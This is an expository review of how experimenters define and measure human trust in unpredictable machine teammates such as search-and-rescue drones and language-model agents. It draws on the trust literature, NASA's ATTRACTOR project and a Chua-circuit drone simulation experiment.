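# Measuring Trust in Human-Machine Teaming Experiments with Non-Deterministic Systems

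## Trust, machine teammates and unpredictable behaviour

In human-machine teaming, people and machines share a task and depend on each other's actions. Examples include a search party and a group of drones that each cover part of a forest, and a programmer who hands part of a job to an AI agent. Researchers who experiment on such teams want to know how much the people trust the machine and whether its performance justifies that trust. Both questions are harder to answer when the machine is non-deterministic, meaning that an observer cannot predict its next action exactly.

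### Automation, autonomy and teams

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) define automation as a machine's execution of a function that a person used to carry out, such as an autopilot holding a heading. Autonomy is a stronger property. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses the term for systems that govern themselves to some degree and can respond to situations their designers neither programmed nor foresaw. Such a system may also learn, so that its behaviour changes over time.

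Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, illustrate the difference between automation and autonomy with a thought experiment about a military pilot. The pilot sets the autopilot as comfortably as a passenger picks a floor in a lift, but would probably recoil if an autonomous drone replaced their human wingman on a dangerous mission. The autopilot does a narrow job that the pilot can check, while the drone has to help in circumstances that nobody specified beforehand. Lyons and colleagues concede that machines are deterministic and algorithmic, so the line between automation and autonomy depends on the observer. This matters little for a trust experiment, because a participant's trust responds to what the participant can foresee, whatever an engineer could work out from the source code.

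Teaming also differs from supervision. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, distinguish a single operator overseeing automated equipment from a team in which people and autonomous agents hold distinct roles and depend on each other's work. They cite evidence that the two differ in practice, and their review of trust measures covers the supervisor. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021), in *Trusted Partners*, a study of American military AI, noted that much of the research on human-machine trust concerned automated or traditional expert systems, and notably less of it concerned autonomous ones. A researcher who borrows a questionnaire from a study of factory controllers should therefore check that its questions still make sense for a drone teammate.

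### Where the unpredictability comes from

Some machines use randomness by design. A language model, the core of many current AI agents, scores every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, turns the scores into probabilities, and often uses them to pick a token at random. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) traces how one such pick can affect what an agent does later. The agent's software reads the model's output as an action, carries it out, and adds the result to the model's next input. A customer-support agent that receives the same complaint twice may therefore check the account in one run and escalate to a human in the other.

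The draw is repeatable, though, because it comes from a pseudo-random number generator. Hydari and Iqbal write the output as Y = D(P(· | S), R), where S is the agent's current state, P the model's probabilities given that state, D the rule for picking tokens and R the state of the generator. If all of these and the way the hardware does its arithmetic stay fixed, Y is the same every time. An experimenter with full control of the model can therefore replay the same draws for every participant.

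Learning during use is harder to control. A drone that has updated itself over thirty flights may take a different path from the one it took on its first, even under identical conditions, so the first and thirty-first participants may work with machines that behave differently. The experimenter can freeze the learned model, but the machine being studied then no longer adapts.

Tiny differences in input or computation can also make a system's behaviour unpredictable, even when no chance is involved. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes commercial language models whose answers vary even at temperature zero, the setting at which the model always takes the highest-scoring token. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) traces this variation to rounding. Computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition can change the last digit. A server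 adds in a different order when it processes several requests together than when it processes one alone, and if two tokens have nearly equal scores, the last digit can determine which one the model chooses. In models that reason at length, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of reasoning and affect the accuracy of the answer. Users who cannot see what else the server is processing cannot predict these changes.

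Finally, the environment may present more situations than anyone can list. Konaev and colleagues cite the self-driving Uber car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. Its software had recognised pedestrians with high accuracy in simulation, but investigators found that it handled unexpected behaviour poorly, such as jaywalking or walking beside a bicycle. Even a fully repeatable program can surprise people in situations its designers did not anticipate. Fixing the random seed does not solve this problem, because a web page, a database or the weather can still change between participants.

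### A search-and-rescue drone with no clear limits

NASA's ATTRACTOR project, which ran from October 2017 to 2020, tried to determine what would justify trust in teams of autonomous machines. In *ATTRACTOR*, a fact sheet on the project, Alexandrov and Allen (2021) identified poor understanding of such systems' reliability as a chief barrier to their use in aviation, because it impedes certification. The project aimed to find computable estimates of trust and trustworthiness that could eventually inform certification rules.

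The project used search and rescue as its test case. *ATTRACTOR*, its overview paper by Allen, Alexandrov and Puig-Navarro, describes a fifteen-step mission to find a child who has gone missing near some woods and a building. Several drones map the woods while another enters the building through a partly open door, determines that a person inside is not the child, and signals that it is too large for a small opening ahead. The operator sends in a ground rover, which finds the child under a desk. The machines perform most of the steps without human intervention. The researchers rehearsed the mission and flight-tested its subsystems, but the pandemic delayed the integrated flight indefinitely. The paper's discussion of unpredictability is therefore based on engineering analysis, without data from a flight of the whole team.

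The analysis starts from the safe operating envelope, the range of conditions within which an aircraft stays under control. For a traditional aircraft, engineers know where the envelope ends and can predict what happens beyond it. Allen and colleagues give two reasons why engineers may be unable to define one for the search drone. First, its camera feeds software that learned to recognise objects from examples, and a change to a few pixels, invisible to a person, can make that software badly misclassify an image. Engineers may be unable to tell in advance which small changes will do this, so they cannot set limits that exclude them. Second, the drone may also need to revise its own models in flight. Traditional verification treats the model as fixed, so its results may no longer hold after a revision.

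Allen and colleagues attribute these problems to limits on what anyone can know, an idea they adapt from the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. Any description of the forest leaves out detail that may turn out to matter. Future accidents are a matter of probability, and past ones, such as a months-old software error or a fresh crack in an engine housing, may have gone unnoticed and may set off a cascade of failures. The models and computers also have limited accuracy. These limits would affect even a drone with no random element in its software.

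A sceptic could answer that aviation already accepts this sort of ignorance, since authorities license human pilots on training and tests without understanding the pilot's brain. Allen and colleagues accept the comparison, but reply that experience shows the method works for people, on average, whereas the designers of a machine must know its mechanisms and their uncertainties explicitly. Learned vision software hardly meets that demanding standard, so an experimenter can only estimate the drone's trustworthiness from its performance in the situations tested, and can say little about others.

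### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

When a driver uses a satellite-navigation app, trustworthiness is a property of the app, namely how dependably it finds a fast, open road. Trust is the driver's attitude that the app will get them there on time, although it might not. Reliance is following the app's instruction to turn left.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, treat trust as an attitude shaped by beliefs about the machine. This attitude shapes an intention, which leads to action if circumstances permit. Other researchers, including ATTRACTOR's engineers, define trust as the willingness to act. In Lee and See's account, circumstances often keep people from acting on their level of trust. A driver lost in a strange city may follow a navigation app while doubting every turn, and a local who trusts the app completely may leave it off because typing the address takes longer than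 the drive. Lee and See list workload and self-confidence among the other influences on behaviour, and note that operators sometimes lack the time to switch on automation they trust.

The driver may be wrong about how trustworthy the app is. Wong, Han and colleagues (2025), in *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, observe that computing researchers have mostly studied actual trustworthiness while human-factors researchers have studied perceived trustworthiness, which makes their results hard to compare on the same task. Testing whether trust is deserved requires measuring both in the same experiment.

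Trust also needs something at stake. Kohn and colleagues point out that without uncertainty and risk, certainty and control replace trust. A machine's unpredictable behaviour creates that uncertainty, which is one reason such machines are good subjects for trust research, although they are also awkward to study.

### Relying too much and too little

Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" to mean overreliance on automation and "disuse" to mean its neglect or underuse. Lee and See give an example of each. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

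False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and it is easy to underestimate how many an accurate alarm will produce. Suppose an alarm detects 99% of faults, sounds wrongly in 1% of fault-free hours, and monitors a machine that develops a fault in one of every thousand hours. In 100,000 hours it will detect 99 of the 100 faults and raise 999 false alarms. About ten in every eleven alarms will be false, so an operator will usually be right to ignore any single alarm, but an operator who ignores them all will miss every fault.

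People can trust a machine too much or too little, so higher trust is not in itself a good result. A display that increases trust in a search drone helps a team that wrongly ignores the drone, but endangers one that already relies on it too much. Designers need to know which kind of team they have, and accidents are poor evidence of this. The record of a ship's grounding shows whether the crew relied on the equipment, but investigators have to guess whether they did so because they trusted it or because they were busy.

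Laboratory work on trust in automation began with simulated process plants. Wong and colleagues date the first study focused on the subject to 1987, when Bonnie Muir proposed a model of trust in automation, and find only scattered papers until the mid-1990s. In a typical experiment, a volunteer ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and chose between automatic and manual control as faults appeared. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reported four such experiments. A fault affected trust over several later trials, and a statistical model combining trust, self-confidence and individual bias explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of three automatic controllers. Muir and Neville Moray, in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), found that operators monitored automation less the more they trusted it. Later experiments have also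 used games, aviation, emergency response and medicine. Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, reviewed 104 experiments on human-AI teams from 2015 to 2025 and found that trust was the second most common main subject, with 15 studies, after performance, with 24.

Muir and Moray concluded that trust in a machine grows first from faith, then from its dependability and last from its predictability. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) repeated the procedure with undergraduates and found that dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout. Its participants also used automatic control more than the original participants did. People may have changed in the intervening 25 years, or the original pattern may have been less general than it seemed, and one replication is not enough to tell which.

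### Measuring something nobody can observe

Trust is a latent variable, so researchers cannot observe it directly. They infer it from measures such as ratings on a scale, whether an operator reaches for the override switch, and changes in heart rate. Each of these has causes besides trust; an operator may reach for the switch out of boredom, for example.

Such a record is useful only if it is reliable and valid. A reliable measure gives similar scores when the thing it measures has not changed. Papers on trust also use "reliable" to describe machines that seldom fail, sometimes using both senses on the same page. Validity is the degree to which the scores reflect trust rather than something related, such as liking for the machine or confidence in one's own skill. A questionnaire that consistently measures liking is reliable, but it is not a valid measure of trust.

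Poor reliability does its own damage, because it hides real relationships. Statisticians express reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences and not from error. The correlation a researcher can expect to see between two measures is then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second).

If the true correlation between trust and reliance is 0.6, and the two measures have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.35. A researcher could easily conclude that trust hardly matters to behaviour, when measurement error has weakened the correlation.

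Non-deterministic machines complicate both properties. Trust changes with experience, so measuring the same person twice may not show whether a measure is reliable. If the score drops from one flight to the next, the measure may be unreliable or the drone may have flown badly. Two people in the same experimental condition may also see the drone behave differently, in which case the spread in their scores combines measurement error with real differences in trust. Researchers have to record what each participant saw to tell these apart.

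Researchers must define trust before they can check whether a score is a valid measure of it. Kohn and colleagues found that newcomers to the field often write their own questions without validating them, and that many established measures of "trust" capture one facet of it or a judgement of the machine's trustworthiness. Two experiments on trust can therefore disagree because they measured different things.

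## Choosing a definition of trust

Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, count more than a hundred definitions of trust in technology and more than 60 proposed measures of trust in AI and autonomous systems. Most of the definitions describe trust as a belief or feeling, a willingness to act, or a behavior. The choice of definition affects how an experiment is run, because experimenters have to ask participants what they think but observe what they do.

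### Expectation, attitude, willingness and action

Some authors define trust as an expectation. Lee and See cite the sociologist Bernard Barber, who described trust as expecting someone to perform a role competently. *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model* (Razin and Feigh, 2023) places Muir and Moray in the same group. An experimenter using this definition can ask participants to forecast, for example, the chance that a search drone will find a missing child before dark. Definitions of trust as a belief or as confidence are similar. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) cites one in which trust is confidence, based on past interactions, that the machine will act as the person expects and to the person's benefit.

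Lee and See define trust as an attitude that the machine will help achieve one's goals despite uncertainty and possible harm. This attitude includes how a person feels about the risk as well as how likely they think the machine is to succeed. Two operators may both give a drone an 80% chance of success and still differ in attitude, because only one of them is comfortable with a 20% chance of failure.

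*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a person's willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important to that person, whether or not the person can supervise it. The definition concerned people in organisations, but automation researchers have borrowed it, and Lee and See described it as the most widely used definition of trust. Automation researchers still tend to write about attitudes, while researchers on trust between people write about willingness. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because automation research developed alongside theories of technology acceptance, which explain people's use of a product by an attitude that shapes their intention to use it.

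Allen and colleagues, engineers on NASA's ATTRACTOR project, define trust in terms closer to behaviour, as the degree of a participant's willingness to accept direction or advice from another participant in the system. They call this "actionable trust" because the participant then acts on the advice. They wanted criteria that a computer could calculate during a flight, and they reasoned that however much information a team shares, only one decision causes an action. Their definition also covers a machine that takes advice from another machine, which a definition of trust as an attitude can hardly do.

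Some authors equate trust with reliance. Razin and Feigh give a 2011 paper by Peter Hancock and colleagues as an example. Equating the two makes trust easy to record, but it mixes trust with the other influences on behaviour that Lee and See list.

Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, offer a way to reconcile the attitude and the willingness: people weigh the attitude against perceived risk, and the result is the willingness. A driver may thus trust a navigation app but not intend to follow it, because they expect their usual road to get them there on time. Wisniewski and colleagues would call the attitude "perceived trustworthiness" and keep the word "trust" for the intention. These terms leave no separate name for the overall attitude that Lee and See distinguish from beliefs about particular qualities of the machine.

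Razin and Feigh try to cover the whole field with a single definition. They define trust as a state in which another party has power over some of a person's goals, and the person believes that they could not get a better net result alone. The state may be an attitude, a belief, an expectation, a judgement, a willingness, confidence or reliance. This definition is useful for comparing questionnaires from different traditions, which was their purpose, but less useful for designing an experiment because it leaves open what to measure. It also makes trust depend on a comparison with the person's own abilities. A skilled pilot who thinks the drone is excellent, but that they are slightly better, would not trust it under this definition, whereas Lee and See would record high trust in the drone and higher self-confidence.

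### Mayer's model, part by part

Mayer and colleagues also modeled how trust arises and what it leads to. Kohn and colleagues used this model to sort thirty measures of trust in automation because it separates trust from its causes and effects. Only one of the model's six parts is trust itself. The search for the missing child illustrates all six.

Perceived trustworthiness is the operator's judgement of the drone's ability (its skills), integrity (whether it keeps to principles the operator accepts) and benevolence (whether its aims match the operator's). Kohn and colleagues suggest measuring it with questionnaires before or during the interaction. They recommend repeating the questions because each judgement's influence on trust changes as the operator gains experience.

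**Propensity to trust.** Some operators are more willing than others to trust a machine they have never seen. Researchers have to measure this with a questionnaire before the first interaction. Kohn and colleagues describe propensity as stable, but the evidence in Lee and See's review suggests it is only moderately so. When people took a well-known test of trust in other people twice, seven months apart, their scores correlated at only 0.56. A high propensity to trust does not make someone gullible either. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers detected only 18.7%.

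**Trust** is a person's willingness to be vulnerable, which exists before they act on it. Kohn and colleagues list questionnaires and bodily signals as ways to measure it during or after the interaction. Of the sixteen kinds of self-report they examined, seven cover both trust and perceived trustworthiness, so a single score may mix the two.

**Perceived risk**, as Mayer and colleagues define it, is the gains and losses that the person sees in the situation, apart from anything to do with this particular partner. If trust exceeds perceived risk, the person takes the risk. An operator with moderate trust might therefore send the drone over an empty field but not over a crowded car park. Kohn and colleagues leave the direct measurement of risk out of their review because they argue that risk belongs to the situation and feedback does not change it. But feedback probably does change perceived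 risk, since an operator who watches a drone clip a power line learns about power lines as well as about the drone. Kohn and colleagues also list heart rate and the skin's electrical activity as signs of both trust and perceived risk, so an experimenter who records them without asking about risk cannot tell which one changed.

**Risk-taking in the relationship** is behaviour such as the operator sending the drone, following its advice or no longer checking its video. Seven of the nine behavioural measures that Kohn and colleagues list measure this kind of behaviour. It is evidence of trust but does not prove it, since people also gamble on systems they don't trust.

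**Outcomes.** Whether the drone finds the child changes the operator's next judgement of the drone's ability, integrity and benevolence. Kohn and colleagues advise against using outcomes as a measure of trust, because outcomes depend partly on the machine's accuracy. A non-deterministic drone may succeed more often for some participants than for others, which can change their later judgements. This is one more reason to record each participant's realised reliability, the share of the drone's attempts that the participant saw succeed.

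A definition that includes vulnerability also requires that participants have something to lose. Experimenters usually give participants money that they may then lose, but Greenberg and Marble (2023), in *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming*, doubt that this makes most people feel vulnerable. They instead built a virtual-reality escape room where a person and a robot must work together to solve the puzzles. The person can fall from heights into pits of hazards, and the robot can save or betray them. Few laboratories will go that far, but any experimenter who uses Mayer's definition should be able to say what participants stood to lose.

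### Can a machine be benevolent?

Ability is easy to apply to machines as well as people, but integrity and benevolence are not. Lee and See replace ability with performance, which is what the automation does and how well. They replace integrity with process, which is how the automation works, in particular whether its algorithms suit the situation. They replace benevolence with purpose, which is why the designers built the automation and whether the operator is using it as intended.

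For the search drone, an operator judges performance from the number of test dummies it has found, process from an explanation of how it divides up the forest, and purpose from knowing that its designers built it for search and rescue. An operator who has watched many flights can also infer something about the process, and one who knows the purpose can guess at the performance before the first flight. Lee and See report that trust is fragile when it rests on only one of these bases, but can be quite stable when it rests on several. An experiment that gives participants only a success rate may therefore produce unusually volatile trust.

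Lee and See's version loses part of the original meaning of integrity. A drone whose algorithms suit the forest perfectly may still film people in their gardens, and an operator who objects to that is concerned with integrity in the original sense. Razin and Alexander stay closer to that sense. They divide trust into expectations that the system is competent, that it will respect norms, laws and ethics, and that it supports the person's goal. Their definition suits systems that make choices with moral consequences, while Lee and See's suits systems such as a pump controller.

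Greenberg and Marble think the idea fails in either version. They argue that a machine cannot itself be benevolent or malevolent, honest or corrupt, and that any such qualities come from its designers. That leaves ability, which engineers reduce to reliability, so Greenberg and Marble question why anyone still uses the word "trustworthiness". They would replace calibration of trust with calibration of reliance, which compares how reliable a person thinks the machine is with how reliable it has proved to be.

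They are probably right about the machine, but Mayer's model concerns what the person perceives. If an operator believes that the drone "wants" to help, or that its manufacturer cares more about sales than safety, that belief can affect trust even if it is false. Kohn and colleagues note that people may see some machines as having no integrity or benevolence, and that one questionnaire lets participants skip questions that do not apply. The number of participants who skip them is also useful data.

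### Disposition, situation and learning

Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir (2015) offered a framework that accounts for factors such as a tired operator or an unfamiliar task, which have no obvious place in Mayer's model. The National Academies describe it as three layers of trust: dispositional, situational and learned. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines and corresponds to Mayer's propensity. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, and learned trust depends on the person's knowledge and experience of the system. Pak et al. (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, described the framework as the most detailed then available on how trust might depend on the domain in which people use a technology.

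The layers help an experimenter decide what to hold constant. If trust in the drone falls between the first flight and the third, learned trust may have fallen because the drone performed badly. But if the third flight took place at dusk with a second task to do, the cause may be situational, and trust may recover the next morning without any change in the drone. The experimenter can separate the two causes by varying the order of the conditions between participants. Dispositional trust matters most at the start. Kohn and colleagues describe a rapid shift, once the interaction begins, from trust that reflects the person's disposition to trust that reflects experience with the machine. The results of a ten-minute experiment with a new drone may therefore depend more on the participants' dispositions than on the drone.

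### Whose trust, and in what?

Tate (2021) argues in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* that there is more than one kind of trust in a machine, although all these definitions assume there is only one. Passengers, regulators, insurers, the manufacturer and other road users all need to "trust" a self-driving car, but these groups need different evidence. When American Airlines brought back the Boeing 737 Max after its grounding, it publicised that the captain's wife and the first officer's mother were on the first flight. That may have reassured passengers, but it was irrelevant to a regulator.

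Tate also rejects the idea that designers can "build in" trust, a phrase that Konaev and colleagues, among others, had used. Trust belongs to people, who may not respond to a design as the designers hoped. Tate would rather discuss assurance and operators' appropriate reliance on a system. Assurance means that the authorities have enough justified confidence in the system to permit its use in a stated context.

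Tate's definition of trustworthiness has three conditions: (1) people who use the system correctly can depend on it to do its job well, (2) they can depend on it to do nothing undesirable, and (3) the people who are supposed to work with it can be depended on to use it correctly. A self-driving car that requires a bored driver to take over suddenly after hours of inactivity fails the third condition, however good its software. An experimenter who accepts that condition cannot establish a drone's trustworthiness by testing the drone alone.

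Razin and Alexander accept most of this, including the point that different groups need different evidence, but they defend measuring trust. Their main example is the Patriot missile system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in 2003, killing three aircrew. Its operators had time to examine the tracks and stop the engagements, but they had learned in training to trust the system instead of questioning it. The shootdowns show that overreliance can kill. Like other accidents, they are weaker evidence about trust, because operators may follow their training while privately doubting the system.

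A better reply is that the experimenter already answers Tate's question when designing a good experiment, by deciding whose trust to study and specifying the task, the conditions and the stakes. "Do people trust drones?" is too vague to test, so the experimenter might instead ask "How far does this operator trust this drone to search this wood before dark?" Tate also cannot do without the operator's trust altogether. Tate accepts that a team's performance often depends directly on how inclined the operator is to rely on the machine, and calls that inclination the nearest thing to trust in the ordinary sense. The objection does rule out careless generalisation, since a result about operators' trust is weak evidence on whether a regulator should approve the drone.

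### Trust between partners

Many studies define trust as reliance on a machine or compliance with it, or measure it that way. The National Academies' committee considers this adequate when the machine has a narrow, well-defined job, but not in a team, where trust develops over many interactions and the partners' immediate goals may diverge. For example, a drone might leave its assigned sector because another drone has photographed a small footprint elsewhere. An operator who has not seen the photograph may take this for disobedience and trust the drone less, even though leaving was the right response.

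Much of the committee's case comes from Erin Chiou and John Lee (2021). They emphasise responsivity, the degree to which a machine adapts effectively to the person and the situation. A responsive drone that left its sector would show the operator the photograph, and would change its plan if the operator knew that the footprint belonged to a member of the search party. Chiou and Lee also distinguish coordination from cooperation. Coordination means timing and arranging joint decisions, such as which partner searches the wood first. Cooperation requires someone to give up an individual goal for the team, as when an operator abandons a nearly finished sector to replace a drone's battery.

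The committee recommends writing out a task's "situation structure" to find out which of the two the task involves. This is usually a two-by-two table of each partner's choices and the outcome of each combination. The table may also show that reliance has little to do with trust in the machine's ability. For example, relying on a drone that searches worse than a person would can make sense if it frees the person for something more important.

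These are good reasons not to define trust as reliance, but they do not count against Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude, which includes goals and uncertainty. Mayer's model also lets trust develop, since outcomes affect the next judgement. However, it does not include a partner that changes in response to the person, so an experimenter who studies adaptive drones needs to record what both the person and the drones do.

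Cooperation is an imperfect measure of trust because an operator may help the drone on the mission commander's orders rather than because they trust it. The cooperation is also one-sided, since a drone has no interests of its own to sacrifice, although a participant may react as if it did. Measuring cooperation is therefore a useful supplement to asking people about their trust in long team tasks, but a poor replacement for it.

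### When nobody can predict the machine

Some definitions make prediction a condition of trust. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) describe two three-stage definitions of trust in automation. In both, the first stage is an accurate mental model that lets the operator understand and predict the system. Read strictly, such definitions would rule out trust in a non-deterministic drone at the first stage.

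Greenberg and Marble take nearly the opposite view, defining trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another's unpredictable actions. By this definition, trust would be almost irrelevant to a machine whose behaviour never varied. They also criticise an experiment that found higher trust in a robot among people who controlled it, because someone who controls a robot hardly needs to trust it.

The two positions are closer if one separates actions from results. Imagine a drone that takes a different path through the trees on every flight and finds the test dummy in 19 flights out of 20. People can predict fairly well that it will find the dummy, even though they can't predict its next turn. Definitions of trust as an expectation therefore still work, provided that the experimenter asks about the result and not the path. Mayer's definition, which refers to a particular action that matters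 to the person, also works if that action is finding the dummy rather than turning left at the stream. Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude needs no adjustment because it already concerns goals. Definitions based on confidence from past interactions work less well, because a drone that learns may no longer behave as the participant remembers.

Results may be unpredictable too, especially where nobody has tested the drone. Allen and colleagues observe that people usually associate trustworthiness with predictability, but that systems may not be predictable enough in complex environments. Trust could instead be defined as confidence that the drone will stay within limits. For example, the operator may not know where it will fly but be sure that it will stay at least 30 metres from the rescue helicopter.

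In Tate's terms, limits of this kind can show that the drone avoids undesirable behaviour, but not that it does its job. For example, a drone could hover over the car park until its battery runs low and stay within every limit without finding anyone. An experimenter should therefore ask one question about success and another about harm, because a participant may reasonably answer them differently.

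A limit also needs supporting evidence. If the drone has completed 300 flights without a breach, the usual 95% upper bound on its breach rate is about 3/300, or one flight in a hundred. This bound assumes that future flights will resemble past ones, but engineers have little basis for assuming that with learned vision software. Razin and Alexander recommend using simulation to find the edges of safe operation, along with assurance cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They concede that some things will always remain beyond what people can know and control.

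A limit is easier to defend when a separate, simpler system enforces it, such as a conventional program that intervenes whenever the drone gets too close to the helicopter. The operator's confidence then depends on that system, and the experimenter should say so, because participants may report high trust in "the drone" when they actually trust the system that restrains it.

### An operator in a hurry

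Whether an operator counts as trusting a machine can depend on the definition of trust. In an invented example, a drone searching for a missing child at dusk proposes a route along a stream. The operator suspects that the child went up to the ridge, and estimates a 40% chance that the drone's route will find the child. Planning a better route would take ten minutes, and the operator estimates that it would have only a 30% chance of success because the light would be poor by then. The operator therefore accepts the drone's route.

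An experimenter who defines trust as reliance would record that the operator trusted the drone, while one who defines it as an expectation would record 40%. If the experimenter used Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude, the operator might choose 3 on a seven-point scale. On a questionnaire about perceived trustworthiness, the operator might rate the drone low on performance and high on purpose.

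Willingness is harder to score. Wisniewski and colleagues would expect the operator to be willing, because the drone offered better odds than the alternative. But the operator may say yes when asked "Were you willing to let the drone choose?" and no when asked "Would you let this drone choose routes for you?" Actionable trust is difficult to score for the same reason. The operator accepted the drone's direction and acted on it, so a computer log would show full trust, and only a question about the degree of willingness would reveal the reluctance. Under Razin and Feigh's broad formulation, the operator trusts the drone despite the doubts, because they believe they could not do better alone. An experimenter using Chiou and Lee's approach would examine whether the operator then mentioned the ridge, whether the drone adapted, and whether the operator accepted its next proposal more readily.

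The experimenter can measure the deadline's effect by running the same choice without it. Suppose that 90% of operators accept the route when they have two minutes and 50% when they have an hour. An experimenter who defines trust as reliance has to conclude that the deadline made people trust the drone more. One who measures the attitude separately can report that trust stayed the same while reliance rose, which is more believable and more useful to a designer. Wisniewski and colleagues argue more generally that use is a reliable measure of trust only if the experimenter controls for influences such as workload.

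For most experiments with unpredictable machines, Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude is the best starting point. It does not require anyone to predict the machine's actions, and it lets the experiment test how trust relates to reliance. However, participants have to report the attitude themselves, and they may do so badly. An experimenter who needs to know whether crews will send the drone out should also measure willingness, as Mayer defines it, and ask about risk. The table shows what an experimenter commits to by choosing each definition.

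| Definition of trust | What to measure | When |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation or confidence (Muir and Moray) | A forecast that the machine will succeed at a stated task | Before each task |
| Belief in the machine's qualities (perceived trustworthiness) | Ratings of performance, process and purpose | Before first use, then repeatedly |
| Attitude (Lee and See) | A rating of trust in the machine for a stated goal | Before the decision to rely on it, and again after the outcome |
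| Willingness to be vulnerable (Mayer and colleagues) | Willingness to hand over the task, with a separate rating of risk | Once the participant knows the stakes, before the decision |
| Actionable trust (Allen and colleagues) | Degree of willingness to accept a piece of advice, and whether the person acts on it | At each piece of advice |
| Reliance (Hancock and colleagues) | Choices, with the workload and time available | Throughout the task |
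| Dispositional, situational and learned trust (Hoff and Bashir) | Propensity to trust; ratings under different conditions; change with experience | Before first use; in each condition; after each outcome |
| Trust between partners (Chiou and Lee) | What the person gives up to help the machine, and how the machine adapts | Over many interactions |

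## A worked example from NASA: confidence in a drone's arrival

An operator may trust a drone to stay within limits without knowing where it will fly next. *Operator Trust Function for Predicted Drone Arrival* describes an experiment based on this idea, which Anna Trujillo ran at NASA's Langley Research Center. Nine people watched a simulated drone wander around its planned path and rated their confidence that it would reach its gate, a point in the air with a set arrival time. Trujillo then fitted an equation that predicts the last rating of each flight.

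### Verifying limits instead of actions

Trujillo envisioned one operator in charge of several vehicles with different missions. Vehicles that replan around weather and other aircraft can behave in an essentially infinite number of ways, so nobody can check in advance that every action will be correct. Trujillo proposed verifying limits on a vehicle's behaviour instead, and showing operators what could happen within those limits. This was meant to keep operators from overriding the vehicle needlessly or relying on it outside its limits.

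To study this, an experimenter needs a drone whose errors participants cannot predict but the experimenter can keep within limits. Random numbers or a hidden human operator could supply such errors. Trujillo instead used a simulated Chua's circuit, a simple electronic circuit whose voltages and current never settle into a repeating pattern if its components have suitable values.

### A chaotic circuit as the source of error

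Galias and Tucker, in *On the Existence of the Double Scroll Attractor for the Chua's Circuit*, describe one version of the circuit with three equations:

C₁ · dx₁/dt = (x₂ − x₁)/R − g(x₁)

C₂ · dx₂/dt = (x₁ − x₂)/R + x₃

L · dx₃/dt = −x₂ − R₀x₃

x₁ and x₂ are the voltages across two capacitors, C₁ and C₂, and x₃ is the current through an inductor, L. R and R₀ are ordinary resistances, and g describes a special resistor that keeps feeding power into the circuit. The equations contain no random term, so an experimenter can replay the same curve of deviations for every participant. Participants still can't predict the curve far ahead by eye. As Brown University's *Chua Circuits* explains, even tiny changes in the starting conditions eventually produce entirely different trajectories.

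The curve also stays within bounds. Galias and Tucker proved this for one set of component values by finding a trapping region, roughly a set of states the circuit cannot leave. They covered the region's edges with more than 6,000 small boxes and used a computer to calculate, with guaranteed limits on rounding error, where trajectories from each box could go next. The proof applies to every trajectory that starts in the region without predicting any of them in detail, which is the kind of guarantee Trujillo wanted for drones.

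A proof that the circuit is chaotic with one set of component values may not hold for another, and Trujillo varied the values between scenarios. One capacitor ranged from 8 to 10 nanofarads, the other from 80 to 100 nanofarads, and the resistance from 1,800 to 2,100 ohms. According to notes from Caltech, the circuit passes from regular oscillation into chaos as its parameters change. Anyone copying the method should check that each setting produces chaos, because participants could learn to anticipate a regular wobble.

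The drone needed four deviations (latitude, longitude, altitude and time), but the circuit has only three varying quantities, so Trujillo ran it twice for each scenario, with the same capacitors and different resistances.

The circuit reproduces an autonomous drone's unpredictability but not its decisions. A real search drone might leave its path to avoid a storm, and an operator who learned the reason might trust it more. Trujillo's drone strayed from its path for no reason that participants could discover.

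### What participants saw and answered

The drone flew four types of path: a level course at constant speed, the same course with a steady climb or descent, a smooth back-and-forth pattern with changing altitude, and a rising or falling helix. At the low deviation level, the circuit could push the drone up to 10 normalised units off its path in each direction and up to 5 seconds off its schedule. The limits were 12 units and 7 seconds at the medium level, and 14 units and 9 seconds at the high level. In one further scenario, the drone ended out of bounds.

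The displays marked an arrival as acceptable if it was within 10 units and 5 seconds of the target. Only the circuit's limits at the low level guaranteed an acceptable arrival. At the other two levels, the limits were wider than the mission required, so even an operator who knew them exactly could not be sure the arrival would be acceptable.

Participants used five displays, each of which added something to the one before:

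1. the drone's current position and its planned path
2. a dot for each of the four dimensions, showing how far off the drone would probably be at the gate, in green if acceptable and red if not
3. bars showing the range of possible deviations
4. numbers for the prediction and the two ends of the range
5. the likelihood of those values, as percentages

The predictions came from the drone's average velocity over the previous five seconds. None of the displays explained why the drone was off course. Trujillo suggests that explaining the reasoning behind a prediction might also affect trust.

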